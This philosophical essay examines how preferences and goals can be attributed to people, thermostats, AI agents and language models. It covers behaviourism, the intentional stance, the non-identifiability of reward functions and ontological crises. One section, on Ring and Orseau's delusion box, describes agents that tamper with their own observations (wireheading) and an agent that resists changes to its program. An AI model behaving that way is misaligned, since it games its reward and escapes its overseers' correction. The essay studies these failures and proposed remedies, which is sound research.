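Behaviourists can accept that people have minds. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends behaviourism as a way to model choice without specifying its causes. People choose out of habit, on impulse, from a sense of duty or after long calculation, and psychologists have no single account of how they do it. A theory of consistent choice applies to all these cases. Researchers have also applied it to rats, pigeons and monkeys, whose psychology presumably differs considerably from ours.

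Sen's diner takes the medium slice of cake when offered three slices, but the small slice when offered only the small and medium ones. The simple definition counts each of these two slices as at least as good as the other, so it implies that he is indifferent between them. This is plainly wrong, since he had a clear view each time about which to take. His choices violate property α, which requires that an agent who picks an option from a set also picks it from any subset that contains it.

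His choices become consistent if we include his manners in the outcomes, but many other details would also make them consistent, and we can't tell from his choices alone that we should include manners and leave out the rest.

Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, point out that several explanations fit the diner's choices equally well. He may dislike being greedy, he may want his host's approval, or he may follow a rule of politeness without wanting anything from it. To find out which, we could ask him or see how he behaves in other company. A behaviourist who counts only his choices of cake has to say that these explanations don't really differ.

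Beliefs can produce the same pattern. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a visitor would rather stay for tea than go home, but goes home when his friend offers him a choice of tea or cocaine. His choices also violate property α, presumably because he learned something about his friend from the offer.

Even a single choice is hard to interpret without knowing what the chooser believes. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) imagines that Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think that the can contains tuna. Thoma accepts that economists must describe options as the agent believes them to be, but considers this a small concession because a preference can still be a choice between options described that way. It may be small for an economist who studies shoppers, since most shoppers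 know what is in the can, but it means that choices reveal preferences only to someone who already knows something about the chooser's beliefs.

People also have preferences that they never get to act on. De Font-Reaulx would rather not have a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never had the chance to run away from one. A behaviourist can say that he would run if he found one. That reply is less convincing for outcomes that nobody can choose, such as winning a lottery rather than losing it. A behaviourist can count what people say about those outcomes as behaviour, but saying that one would rather win is not choosing to win.

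### Preference as a state of mind

On Daniel Hausman's mentalist account, as Thoma describes it, a preference is a "total comparative evaluation". A diner prefers one outcome to another if he judges it better after taking everything relevant into account. "He took the small slice because he preferred it" can then explain his choice, which it couldn't do if preferring the slice just meant choosing it.

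Dietrich and List defend mentalism against the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who argued in 2008 for a "mindless economics". Gul and Pesendorfer held that choices are the only proper evidence for an economic theory, and that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. Dietrich and List reply that the second claim doesn't follow from the first. Archaeologists have only pots and other remains to go on, but their theories are about how people lived. An economist could likewise accept only choices as evidence and still take them as evidence of something else. The phrase "revealed preference" even suggests that a preference is distinct from the choice that reveals it.

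They also give a positive argument for treating beliefs and desires as real. Scientists normally treat as real whatever their best theories refer to, as physicists do with electrons. Economics is a science like any other, and our best theories of human choice refer to beliefs and desires. We should therefore treat these as real too, unless we have special reasons to doubt the theories.

This argument may be too quick. As Dietrich and List themselves say, most economists attach no meaning to the claim that one state has twice the utility of another. So a theory can use numbers that correspond to nothing in the agent. To show that preferences are different, a mentalist has to show that they help explain behaviour in a way that the pattern of choices alone doesn't. The diner is a good example for the mentalist, because someone who knows that he dislikes looking greedy can also predict which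 chair he will take.

Thoma objects to mentalism mainly because she doubts that people have attitudes as specific as the preferences in decision theory, even when they choose deliberately and for good reasons. Those preferences are between outcomes specified in every respect that matters, such as drinking coffee in the morning, on a day when one isn't running late, with enough left for one's flatmate. We ordinarily explain a choice by a broader desire, such as wanting some coffee. Thoma recommends interpreting preferences behaviourally, then inferring the broader desires that explain those preferences.

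Her objection fits Pollock's view that people store values for a few features and compute the rest. If the gardener stores a liking for trees and a liking for birds, those likings explain her choices, and the ranking of whole gardens summarises the choices they lead to. A mentalist could accept this and still call the ranking real, because the gardener could work it out from real attitudes. The disagreement is then mostly about whether to call the stored likings or the ranking a preference.

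Behaviourists and mentalists also read the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem differently. For a behaviourist, the theorem shows how to construct an agent's utilities from its preferences, and those utilities don't have to match anything further. For a mentalist, the utilities were already in the agent's mind, and the theorem at most provides a way to measure them. Okasha (2015) argues in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that the mentalist reading is better for describing how people decide, but that we need the behaviourist one to say how they should decide.

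Advice to maximise average utility might need the behaviourist reading. If utility were a strength of desire that people had before forming any preferences between lotteries, we would have to explain why a rational person should maximise its average rather than, for instance, the average of its square root. On the behaviourist reading, utility is defined as the quantity whose average matches the agent's preferences, so only the axioms need defending.

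Mentalists disagree about whether the thermostat has preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia separates agents that have states of mind, such as humans and perhaps higher animals, from machines, plants and institutions, which don't. A machine's behaviour may fit a ranking, but we can then speak only of preferences "reconstructed from choice". Thoma describes Dietrich and List as functionalists, who count a state as a preference because of the part it plays in producing choices. A functionalist can't deny that the thermostat has preferences just because it is a machine, and has to check whether anything inside it plays that part.

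### Preference as the best interpretation

Dennett distinguishes the "physical stance", in which we explain behaviour by physical processes, from the "intentional stance", in which we explain it by beliefs and desires. Dietrich and List give the example of a cat that comes into the kitchen when its owner prepares food. We could in principle explain this by tracing the signals from the cat's nose to its muscles, but it is far easier to say that the cat wants to eat and believes there is food in the kitchen. If it then smells food in the living room, we can predict that it will go there instead, whereas nobody could redo the neural explanation for the new case.

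Dietrich and List use the example to argue that preferences are real. Dennett is usually understood to hold a less demanding view, on which having a preference means being predictable in this way. Someone who holds that view can say the cat has preferences without knowing what goes on in its brain.

Oesterheld (2018) notes in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* that, as Dennett and others have pointed out, we can take the intentional stance even towards trivial systems. We could say that a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees and believes that it is at 17. But saying that a contact closes below 20 degrees is just as short and predicts everything the thermostat does, so talk of wanting adds nothing. A cat's behaviour, by contrast, is much easier to predict if we say that the cat wants things. So if having preferences depends on how much this interpretation helps,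 a thermostat and a cat differ in degree.

An interpreter also has to choose between different combinations of beliefs and desires, as with Ben and his anchovies. David Lewis thought that a person's choices and sensory evidence always fit more than one combination. The theorems of Ramsey and Savage seem to show the opposite, because they derive both credences and utilities from choices that satisfy certain conditions. Elliott, in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, sides with Lewis and argues that choices radically underdetermine beliefs and desires despite these theorems.

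### Why a rock maximises utility

If having preferences meant only acting as though one maximised some utility function, everything would have preferences, even a rock. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this argument in 2018 against the idea that the coherence theorems show that advanced AI systems will pursue goals.

1. List what the rock does in every situation. It lies still when nothing touches it, and it rolls when something pushes it hard enough.
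2. Let an outcome be a whole history of the world, including everything the rock does.
3. Give utility 1 to every history in which the rock always does what it is on the list as doing, and utility 0 to every other history.
4. In each situation, what the rock does leads to utility 1, and anything else would lead to 0. The rock therefore maximises expected utility.

Any behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches. The preferences that such a function represents satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, since any ranking of lotteries by expected utility does. So the axioms don't distinguish systems that pursue goals from those that don't.

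Shah's critics mostly accept this. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* grants that the argument is technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. One such connection is that the theorems may still describe a system we already know is pursuing something. If a company builds a machine to bring about certain results, circular preferences between those results will make it worse at its job, so the builders have a reason to remove them. But the premise that the machine cares about results comes from what we know about its builders, not from the theorems.

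The obvious remedy is to limit what the utility function may depend on. The thermostat's function depends only on the temperature, which we can measure without knowing what the thermostat does, whereas the rock's function depends on whether the rock does what it would do anyway. We saw the same trick earlier with the attribute "how highly I rank this state", which every agent with a utility function cares about.

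But a strict limit would exclude too much. If we allowed only functions of the final state, and not of how it came about, we would exclude the preferences of Sen's diner, who minds taking the biggest slice and not just who ends up with it. We would also exclude those of someone who wants to keep a promise, because that person cares about the past. If we let outcomes include the agent's own conduct to cover these cases, we also have to allow the rock's utility function again. We then need some other reason to prefer "he dislikes looking greedy" to "he likes doing whatever he does".

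### Opposite goals and the same behaviour

Even with a sensible list of outcomes, we can't infer an agent's goal from its behaviour if we don't know how well it pursues that goal. Suppose a father always loses to his daughter at chess. He may want to win but play badly, or he may be a good player who wants her to win. We could find out by watching him play other people. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a version of the problem that no amount of watching can solve.

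One model divides an agent into two parts. A reward function scores each action in each situation and represents what the agent wants. A planner turns the reward function into behaviour and represents the agent's rationality, including all its biases. An observer sees only the behaviour and must infer both parts from it.

We can do this for the thermostat, which turns the heater on at 17 degrees and off at 21. Suppose the room warms by one degree an hour with the heater on and cools at the same rate with it off. The table scores the options in three ways. "Discomfort" is the number of degrees between the room's temperature an hour later and 20 degrees, "comfort" is minus that number, and the last column gives 1 to whatever the thermostat does.

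| Room now | Heater | Room an hour later | Comfort | Discomfort | Whatever it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17° | On | 18° | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| 17° | Off | 16° | −4 | 4 | 0 |
| 21° | On | 22° | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| 21° | Off | 20° | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At least four combinations of reward and planner produce exactly this behaviour.

- The thermostat wants comfort and always picks the option with the highest score.
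- It wants discomfort and always picks the option with the lowest score, so it is as bad as possible at getting what it wants.
- It wants to do whatever it does, and picks the highest score.
- It wants nothing, and its planner produces this behaviour whatever the reward function is.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour when given that reward function. Their one-line proof is that a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the behaviour anyway. They compare this to Hume's point that one can't derive what ought to be from what is without some further assumption.

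This problem affects any machine meant to learn what people want by watching them. The machine could predict everything a woman does and still be unable to rule out that she wants the opposite of what she seems to want. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the danger by "regret", the gap between how well the machine serves her real goals and how well it could have served them. Whatever the machine does, she might have a goal for which its regret is at least half of the worst possible regret.

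### Whether simplicity helps

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't identify a system's preferences by choosing the simplest combination of preferences and competence that fits its behavior. Scientists normally do choose the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, and "it wants comfort and is good at getting it" does sound much simpler than "it wants discomfort and is perfectly bad at getting it".

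One way to measure a thing's simplicity is by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. If a combination of planner and reward fits an agent's behaviour, we can produce a description of that behaviour by running the planner on the reward, so no such combination can be much simpler than the behaviour. But "it wants to do whatever it does" and "it wants nothing and just behaves this way" add little to a description of the behaviour, so they are among the simplest combinations. A sensible account of a human being is longer, because it also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes. The combination with the opposite goal is only two minus signs longer than the sensible one, with one for the reward and one for the planner.

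Program length depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible combination has the shortest possible program. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and restrict their claim to reasonable languages, although nobody has settled which languages are reasonable. Choosing a language because it gives the right answer doesn't help, since that requires already knowing the answer.

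Oesterheld uses simplicity in a more promising way. He asks how likely it is that a physical object has a given utility function *u*, and answers with Bayes' theorem:

P(*u* | object) = P(object | *u*) × P(*u*) / P(object)

P(*u*) is how plausible the goal is before we look at the object, and it is lower for more complicated goals. P(object | *u*) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximise *u* would have chosen this object.

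Suppose a builder could hang any of 100 devices on the wall, and five of them, including our thermostat, keep a room at 20 degrees equally well. A builder who wanted 20 degrees would choose our thermostat with probability 1/5. All 100 devices also increase entropy, roughly the disorder of their surroundings. If they do so equally well, a builder who wanted more entropy would choose ours with probability 1/100. So if both goals were equally plausible at the start, the choice of our thermostat makes 20 degrees 20 times as likely as entropy to be the builder's goal. This matches the common-sense view that an object doesn't aim at something that would have happened anyway.

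Oesterheld intends the complexity penalty to exclude goals made to fit the object, like the rock's, though it probably does so less firmly than he suggests. For a good chess program, "win" is a short goal and a list of every move it would make is a very long one. But we can also describe the made-to-fit goal as "make the moves that a good player who wanted to win would make". That is only slightly longer than "win", so the penalty still favours "win", but by much less than it would if we had to list every move.

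He avoids the opposite goal by assuming that the imagined chooser is roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann would call this a normative assumption, meaning one about the agent's reward or planner that observation can't establish. They accept such assumptions and think we can't infer anyone's preferences without them. They think we probably share many of these assumptions already, because people often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

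### Changing what the actions do

Another reply is to ask what a system would do if its actions had different effects. In 2022 Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed defining agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently.

A rock fails this test because it rolls down a slope the same way whether a meadow or a lake is at the bottom. The cat passes because it looks for another way in if its owner closes the kitchen door.

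The thermostat fails the test by itself. If an electrician replaces the heater with a cooler and leaves the wiring alone, the thermostat will switch the cooler on at 17 degrees and make the room colder. It had kept the room at 20 only because someone had connected it to a heater. The people who make and install thermostats would change the wiring, which suggests that the preference for 20 degrees was theirs. A more advanced thermostat that tried both positions of its switch, and kept the one that brought the room closer to 20, would pass the test by itself.

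The test gives us a reason to reject the rock's utility function without banning outcomes that include the agent's conduct. Sen's diner would presumably pass it too. If his host explained that leaving the biggest slice is rude in this house, he would take it, but a man who simply liked medium slices would not.

But the test can't distinguish between opposite goals. The advanced thermostat can be described as wanting discomfort and always doing the worst it can by that goal. When the electrician installs the cooler, this description also predicts that the thermostat will reverse its switch, because the option with the lowest discomfort score has changed. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the problem can remain even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every state of its environment, and that watching it in further environments need not help.

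### Looking inside

So far the evidence has come from what a system does or would do, but we can also examine its parts. The simple thermostat has a metal strip that bends with the temperature and a dial that someone has set to 20. If we warm the strip with a finger, the heater turns off although the room is cold. If we turn the dial to 15, the thermostat keeps the room at 15. The strip tracks the temperature and the dial sets the temperature that the thermostat brings about, so a functionalist could call the strip's position a very simple belief and the dial's a very simple desire.

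Turning a thermostat's dial changes its behaviour in an orderly way. This counts against the idea that the thermostat wants nothing and just behaves as it does, but not against the idea that it has the opposite goal. We can describe the same strip, dial and wires as a device that wants to stay near the set temperature and does its best, or as one that wants to get away from that temperature and does its worst.

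Dietrich and List distinguish two kinds of case in which the evidence fits two theories. In the first, one theory is true but we don't know which. In the second, no fact would make one theory true and the other false. The diner belongs to the first kind, because he either minds what his host thinks or he doesn't, and he could tell us. The thermostat seems to belong to the second. Once we know what every part does and would do in other circumstances, there is nothing left to find out about whether it "really" wants discomfort. We can just stipulate that a desire for something is a state that tends to make the system bring that thing about, which is close to how most people use the word.

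With people, the stipulation is a starting point, and the hard part is finding where they depart from it. People forget, misjudge and give in to temptation, so some of what they bring about is not what they want. De Font-Reaulx suggests that we can identify many of these cases because a person's values are connected to each other. If Ben takes a can of anchovies and we know he hates them, we can infer that he took it by mistake. If Miriam gets vaccinated against flu, we can infer that she wants to be vaccinated, and therefore that she wants to avoid flu. We can even infer that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because a scorpion threatens things that nearly everyone wants.

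He adds that a utility function leaves this information out. It can represent that Miriam prefers being vaccinated, but not that she prefers it because of the flu. A machine that learned only her utilities might conclude that she enjoys vaccinations. His method helps someone who already assumes that Miriam is mostly rational to tell small failures of rationality apart from unusual desires. It doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because we could still explain her behavior by reversing all her values at once and supposing that she is perfectly bad at pursuing them.

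### Preferences in language models

Language models can answer questions about what they prefer, so researchers can test them much as they test people. In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked a range of models to choose between pairs of outcomes described in words, and fitted a utility function to each model's answers. They reported that larger models gave more coherent answers, and that a utility function fitted those answers better.

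Unlike the rock's utility function, a good fit of this kind is not trivial. The researchers write the list of outcomes before they see any answers. A list of 100 outcomes has 4,950 pairs, and a utility function has to account for the answers to all of them with 100 numbers. A model that answered at random would rank a quarter of all triples in a circle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. If a model hardly ever does this, its answers have an order that needs an explanation.

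The order of the options can distort the result. A model that always picks the first option will pick each outcome once when a pair is presented in both orders. Averaging then makes the model look indifferent between the outcomes, although its choices depended only on their order. A model that is forced to choose also has no way to express a preferential gap, like the neighbour's between forests and concerts.

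Wording also affects a model's answers, as it does people's. It swayed Tversky and Kahneman's subjects, but this is not usually taken to show that they had no preferences about epidemics. A few reversals would show only that a model's utility function is approximate, like a person's. If rephrasing the questions changed most of a model's answers, we would have no reason to think that it ranked the outcomes rather than the sentences describing them.

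A behaviourist could accept a stable ranking of this kind as the model's preferences without further questions. A mentalist would want to know what produces it, because a model trained on human writing might answer consistently just by reproducing how people usually rank such outcomes. Someone who agrees with Dennett would mainly ask whether the utility function predicts anything besides more answers. One could test this by giving the model a task in which it can bring about either outcome, and seeing whether it acts on the ranking it gave.

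## Whether agents care about the world or about their picture of it

A language model that ranks a wooded ridge above a bare one may be ranking ridges, or only descriptions of ridges. One can ask something similar about the neighbour. She wants the ridge wooded, but she knows it mostly from her kitchen window, so perhaps all she wants is a view of trees. The answer depends on what her utility function takes as inputs, which mathematicians call its domain. There are four main candidates:

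- complete states of the world, down to the last particle
- the agent's observations, such as what the neighbour sees from her window
- variables in the agent's model of the world, such as the number of trees on the ridge, which she infers from what she sees
- propositions, such as "the ridge is wooded", without any complete states behind them

The definition of caring allows an agent to care about the world or about its picture of the world. It requires a state to specify everything that matters to the agent, and what matters could be particles, trees or views of trees.

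### A worried mother

Suppose a mother's son is on a mountain in a storm, and she thinks he has a 60 per cent chance of getting down safely. She can call a rescue team, which would raise his chance to 90 per cent but leave her worrying until morning. Or she can take a pill that will convince her that he is safe and make her forget taking it. She has no time to do both. If his safety adds 10 to her utility and believing that he is safe adds 1, then:

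- calling the team has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 = 9
- taking the pill has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 1 = 7

So she calls the team. If only her own belief mattered to her, she would take the pill.

She acts on her beliefs, since the 60 and 90 per cent are her own credences, but that doesn't mean she is trying to improve her beliefs. She uses her present beliefs to judge what each option would do for her son, and she can see that the pill would do nothing for him. Her later beliefs are a separate attribute, and she cares about them much less.

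An exercise in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes someone whose only basic desire is that a certain person in India is happy. This agent has just two concerns, that the person is happy and that the person is not happy. Neither involves the agent's own experiences or beliefs.

### The experience machine

In *The Experience Machine*, Robert Nozick (1974) asked whether anything matters to people apart from how their lives feel from the inside. He imagined a machine that could give someone any experience she wanted by stimulating her brain. She would think she was writing a great novel or making a friend, but she would be floating in a tank without knowing it.

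Nozick thought we have reasons not to plug into the experience machine for life. One, quoted in the University of Notre Dame's *The Experience Machine*, is that we want to do certain things, and sometimes want the experience of doing them only because we want to do them. According to Florida International University's *Lecture Supplement on Robert Nozick's "The Experience Machine"*, he then added a transformation machine, which turns a person into whatever sort of person she would like to be, and a result machine, which also produces the corresponding results in the world. He thought people would refuse these too, because they want to live their lives themselves, in contact with reality.

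These machines work like an all-else-equal test. If someone turns down the first machine but would accept one that also produces the results, she cares about the results. If she turns down the result machine too, she seems to care about producing the results herself.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, Nozick was arguing against mental statism, the view that only a person's mental states affect how well her life goes. Because this is a view about welfare, a mental statist can accept that the mother wants her son to be safe but deny that his safety makes her life better if she never learns of it.

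There is also some doubt about why people refuse to plug in. Felipe De Brigard reversed the scenario, telling people that their present lives were simulations and asking whether they wanted to unplug. If people strongly valued reality for its own sake, we would expect them to want to leave. In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (de Brigard 2010), he attributes their responses to status quo bias, a reluctance to give up the life one has, whether real or virtual. He concludes that refusing Nozick's machine is not evidence that people value contact with reality. His later chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard 2025), suggests that aversion to risk may also influence their decisions. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Dan Weijers (2014) argues that the alternative scenarios also suffer from status quo bias, and reports several experiments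 aimed at designing a less biased one.

Status quo bias is a good reason to doubt that Nozick's case reveals what most people care about, but it doesn't show that nobody cares about anything beyond their experiences. To remove the bias from the mother's case, suppose she has already taken the pill and is calmly reading when a friend proves it to her. An antidote would bring back her worry in time for her to call the rescue team. If she takes the antidote, she gives up a pleasant status quo for her son's sake.

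### The delusion box

An agent whose utility depended only on its observations might well take the pill. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau study a formal version of this choice in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). Their agents are idealised learners that start with a prior credence in every computable environment and rule out those that don't fit what they observe. They choose the action with the highest expected utility, and their utility functions assign a number to each history of actions and observations.

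Ring and Orseau place a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's senses. The box can change any observation into any other. Each action has two parts, one that affects the world and one that programs the box. At first the box passes observations on unchanged. The agent has to learn that it can reprogram the box, and Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to be as confident of this as their arguments require.

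They compare four agents.

- The reinforcement-learning agent gets utility from a reward signal, which is part of what it observes. It programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step.
- The goal-seeking agent gets utility once, when its observations meet some condition, and prefers this to happen early. It programs the box to show it those observations if that is quicker than achieving the goal in the world.
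- The prediction-seeking agent gets utility whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It programs the box to show it something predictable.
- The knowledge-seeking agent gets utility from ruling out as many possible environments as it can. The box's output teaches it nothing about the world outside, so it doesn't use the box consistently.

The first agent doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Let *p* be its credence that the box exists, and *r* the average reward it expects if the box exists but goes unused. Using the box is worth at least *p* per step, and not using it is worth at most *pr* + (1 − *p*), so the agent will use the box once *p* is above 1/(2 − *r*), which is two-thirds if *r* is 0.5. The goal-seeking agent may need much less confidence, because each step of delay halves the value of its goal. If reaching the goal in the world would take ten steps and faking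 it would take three, a credence above 1/128 is enough.

Ring and Orseau present most of these results as informal arguments, not theorems. They conclude that the first three agents have no interest in the environment itself, and that the knowledge-seeking agent may be the best design for a generally intelligent machine. But that agent also differs from the mother, because it wants to learn about the world and has no preference about what the world is like. It would study a burning forest as readily as a growing one if it could learn as much from either.

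Even an agent that cares only about its observations can have reasons to act on the world. Ring and Orseau consider a reinforcement-learning agent whose program the environment can rewrite. Under certain conditions, this agent behaves exactly like one whose only goal is to survive. It can keep its reward at 1 indefinitely as long as its program stays the same, so it tries to prevent any change. An observer who saw it protecting itself might wrongly infer that it valued its existence for its own sake.

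An agent is "wireheading" when it interferes with its reward signal instead of doing what the signal was meant to reward. Bill Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes to prevent this by calculating utility from the agent's model of the environment. If the model includes the box, the agent can predict that reprogramming the box will change what the agent sees but not the forest. The mother rejects the pill for the same reason. Hibbard accepts that the proposal requires an accurate model, but he thinks agents with bad models have simpler problems, since they can hurt themselves by mistaking a dangerous object for a harmless one.

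### Hidden variables that may match nothing

Calculating utility from a model raises the question of what the model's variables refer to. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth studies an agent that chooses by expected utility and models the world as a network of causes and effects. Most of the variables in the network are latent, meaning that the agent infers them rather than observes them. For example, a person infers from light and sound that there is a tree, or that a friend is happy. Even a perfect reasoner could not always work out the truth from that evidence.

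Wentworth thinks human values are mostly functions of variables in people's models of the world. They can't be functions of complete physical states as physics describes them, because people valued things long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. They aren't functions of people's estimates of the variables either, because someone who wants her friends to be happy doesn't just want to believe that they are. She cares about the true value of the variable "my friends are happy", but that variable is part of her model and might not correspond to anything outside it.

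His example of a variable with no counterpart is the happiness of ghosts. Someone who cares about ghosts wants them to be happy, not just to believe that they are, but there probably aren't any. The pointers problem is to say which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in an agent's model, and what "correspond" means.

The problem has a solution in at least some cases, since "tree" seems to refer to something real. An alien with a very different model of the world could still notice that trees form a repeating pattern, and that it could learn about the others by examining one.

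The definition of caring also covers some cases where an agent cares about something that may not exist. A woman who leaves out rice for her grandmother's ghost may rank states with a contented ghost above states with a hungry one. If there are no ghosts, she still has this ranking, but nothing she does can bring about either kind of state. The definition applies only if her idea of a ghost is clear enough for her to say which states contain one. Otherwise, part of her utility function has no definite inputs.

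An agent can also care about variables that it never evaluates. Wentworth points out that a person can value the happiness of people she will never meet or even think about. She can make decisions without evaluating their happiness because it is the same under every option. This also means that nobody could learn from her choices that she values it.

Wentworth worries mainly about AI systems that try to help people. If a system shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them, she may not notice that one of them contains a genocide. The system might then learn that she prefers genocides that stay out of the news. Asking her to rank the system's actions doesn't solve the problem, because she may be unable to predict or even understand their effects. A premodern thinker, for instance, had no concept of genetic engineering. The system could use her model of the world, which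 may be wrong, or its own, in which the things she cares about may not be defined.

### When the model changes

A single agent faces a similar problem when it replaces its model with a better one. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states or things a model contains. De Blanc imagines an agent that learned classical physics and wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic and have no sharp definition, it no longer knows which states it wants.

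An agent whose utility depends only on its observations avoids the crisis, because its possible observations stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this solution because an agent's builders usually care about its effects on the world, and observations are only a proxy for those effects. *Values*, a wiki page about the theory of agents, likewise describes values over observations as consistent but impoverished.

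De Blanc's own method is to translate the states of the new model back into states of the old one. If *U* is the utility function on the old model and φ is the translation, the utility of a new state *s* is *U*(φ(*s*)). The translation can be uncertain. If a new state has a 50 per cent chance of being each of two old states, its utility is the average of theirs.

To find a good translation, de Blanc considers models with a finite number of hidden states. Each model gives the probability that an action will lead from one state to another, and the probability of each observation in each state. He looks for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that make the two models behave similarly. One can test a pair by translating a new state into the old model, using the old model to predict what an action will do, and translating the result back. The result should be close to the new model's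 direct prediction, and the two models should also predict similar observations. De Blanc measures each mismatch with a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and tries to minimize the total.

He tests the method on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It then learns that there are five places. A computer search from ten random starting points gave this as the best translation:

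| New place | Old place | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | 0 | 0 |
| Second | Second | 0 | 0 |
| Third | Second or third, about equally likely | 0 | About 0.5 |
| Fourth | Third | 0 | 1 |
| Fifth | Fourth | 1 | 0 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as expected. The last column applies the same translation to a different goal, and the result is less obviously right. The agent now most wants to stand in the fourth place. That makes sense if it originally wanted to be one step from the right end, but if it wanted to be two steps from the left end, it should go to the new third place. The translation depends only on the structure of the two models, not on why the agent wanted to stand where it did.

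De Blanc lists several other limits. He calls the method ad hoc. It works only for finite models and requires too much computation for large ones. It doesn't cover agents that acquire new senses or models in which quantities vary continuously. The search also found several locally best translations, so the result may depend on where the search starts.

### When one attribute becomes two

Sometimes a better theory divides an attribute that the agent had treated as one thing. Suppose a collector's utility is the number of pieces of jade she owns. She then learns that "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Let *a* and *n* be the numbers of jadeite and nephrite pieces she owns. The table compares three utility functions she might now have.

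| Collection | Old utility | *a* + *n* | 2*n* | 1.5*a* + 0.5*n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 jadeite | 4 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 jadeite, 2 nephrite | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 nephrite | 4 | 4 | 8 | 2 |

If she had thought each unidentified piece equally likely to be either mineral, all three functions would give such a piece an expected utility of 1. Each would then fit all her earlier preferences between unidentified pieces, although they don't all rank the same one of these collections highest.

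A translation like de Blanc's would turn both minerals into "jade" and so give her *a* + *n*. It couldn't give her either of the other functions, because two new states with the same translation must have the same utility. *a* + *n* suits a collector who likes jade for its colour and toughness. But suppose she wanted the stone that Chinese craftsmen had carved for thousands of years, which was nephrite, since jadeite became common in China only in the eighteenth century. In that case, her desire for jadeite depended on a false belief, and 2*n* describes what she wanted all along.

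She may also have liked the stones without ever thinking about what they were made of. In that case, her earlier preferences may not settle whether she should value the two minerals equally. She can still decide to prefer one, but she would then be forming a new preference rather than discovering an old one.

In a comment on *The Pointers Problem*, Abram Demski, another AI alignment researcher, doesn't think a general rule for matching models can solve the problem, because how to adapt an agent's values to a new model depends on that agent's preferences. People have valued things that turned out not to exist, and he thinks a helper should learn which ways of dealing with this they would endorse. This seems right for the collector who wanted the craftsmen's stone, but a helper would have less to learn from the collector who had no view.

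### Utilities for propositions

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Demski argues that we can describe a rational agent's preferences without assigning utilities to complete worlds. He rejects a view he calls "reductive utility", which makes three claims:

1. Each possible world is, more or less, a complete physical configuration of the universe.
2. A rational agent's preferences are represented by a function from worlds to numbers.
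3. A computer could calculate that function as precisely as one likes.

On this view, someone who cares about beauty needs a utility function that can measure beauty from a description of particles. Demski would instead start from what the agent can think about. He uses the theory of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, which assigns credences and utilities directly to propositions. Propositions about tables and quarks have equal standing in this theory. No proposition has to describe the world completely, and it may always be possible to add more detail. The utilities only have to satisfy Jeffrey's axiom.

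The jade collector shows why this is attractive. When she learns about the two minerals, she can add the propositions "this piece is jadeite" and "this piece is nephrite" without abandoning her old ones. If, for example, she thinks the two equally likely and assigns utility 0 to jadeite and 2 to nephrite, "this piece is jade" still has utility 1.

Demski's argument against the third claim uses a button that an agent can press on any day. Pressing it at some point is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. We can write each possible world as an endless string of digits, with a 1 for the day the agent presses the button and a 0 for every other day. A program could calculate a world's utility by looking for the 1, but it would search forever in a world where the agent never presses the button.

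However, the agent can calculate expected utilities without examining whole worlds. Suppose it starts with a credence of 0.1 that it will never press the button, 0.45 that it will press it on the first day, 0.225 on the second, and so on, halving each time. Its expected utility is then 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. If it hasn't pressed the button after three days, this falls to about 0.6, and after four days to −2.8. Pressing the button immediately is worth 10, so it should do that.

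One reviewer of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* agreed that changes of ontology are a real problem but thought Demski's proposal was not enough to solve it, because it doesn't specify the language of the propositions or how their utilities should change as the agent learns. The reviewer also thought the proposal was unnecessary, because another framework deals with the problem and keeps utility functions, although it has drawbacks of its own.

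The reviewer also doubted that expected utilities are so much easier to calculate. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random and presses the button on day *n* if the program stops after *n* steps. We can calculate the probability of a press on any given day, but no algorithm can calculate to arbitrary precision the probability that the button is ever pressed. Demski later said that he had combined several separate points into a false dichotomy for illustration. One can assign utilities to complete worlds without requiring that a computer can calculate them.

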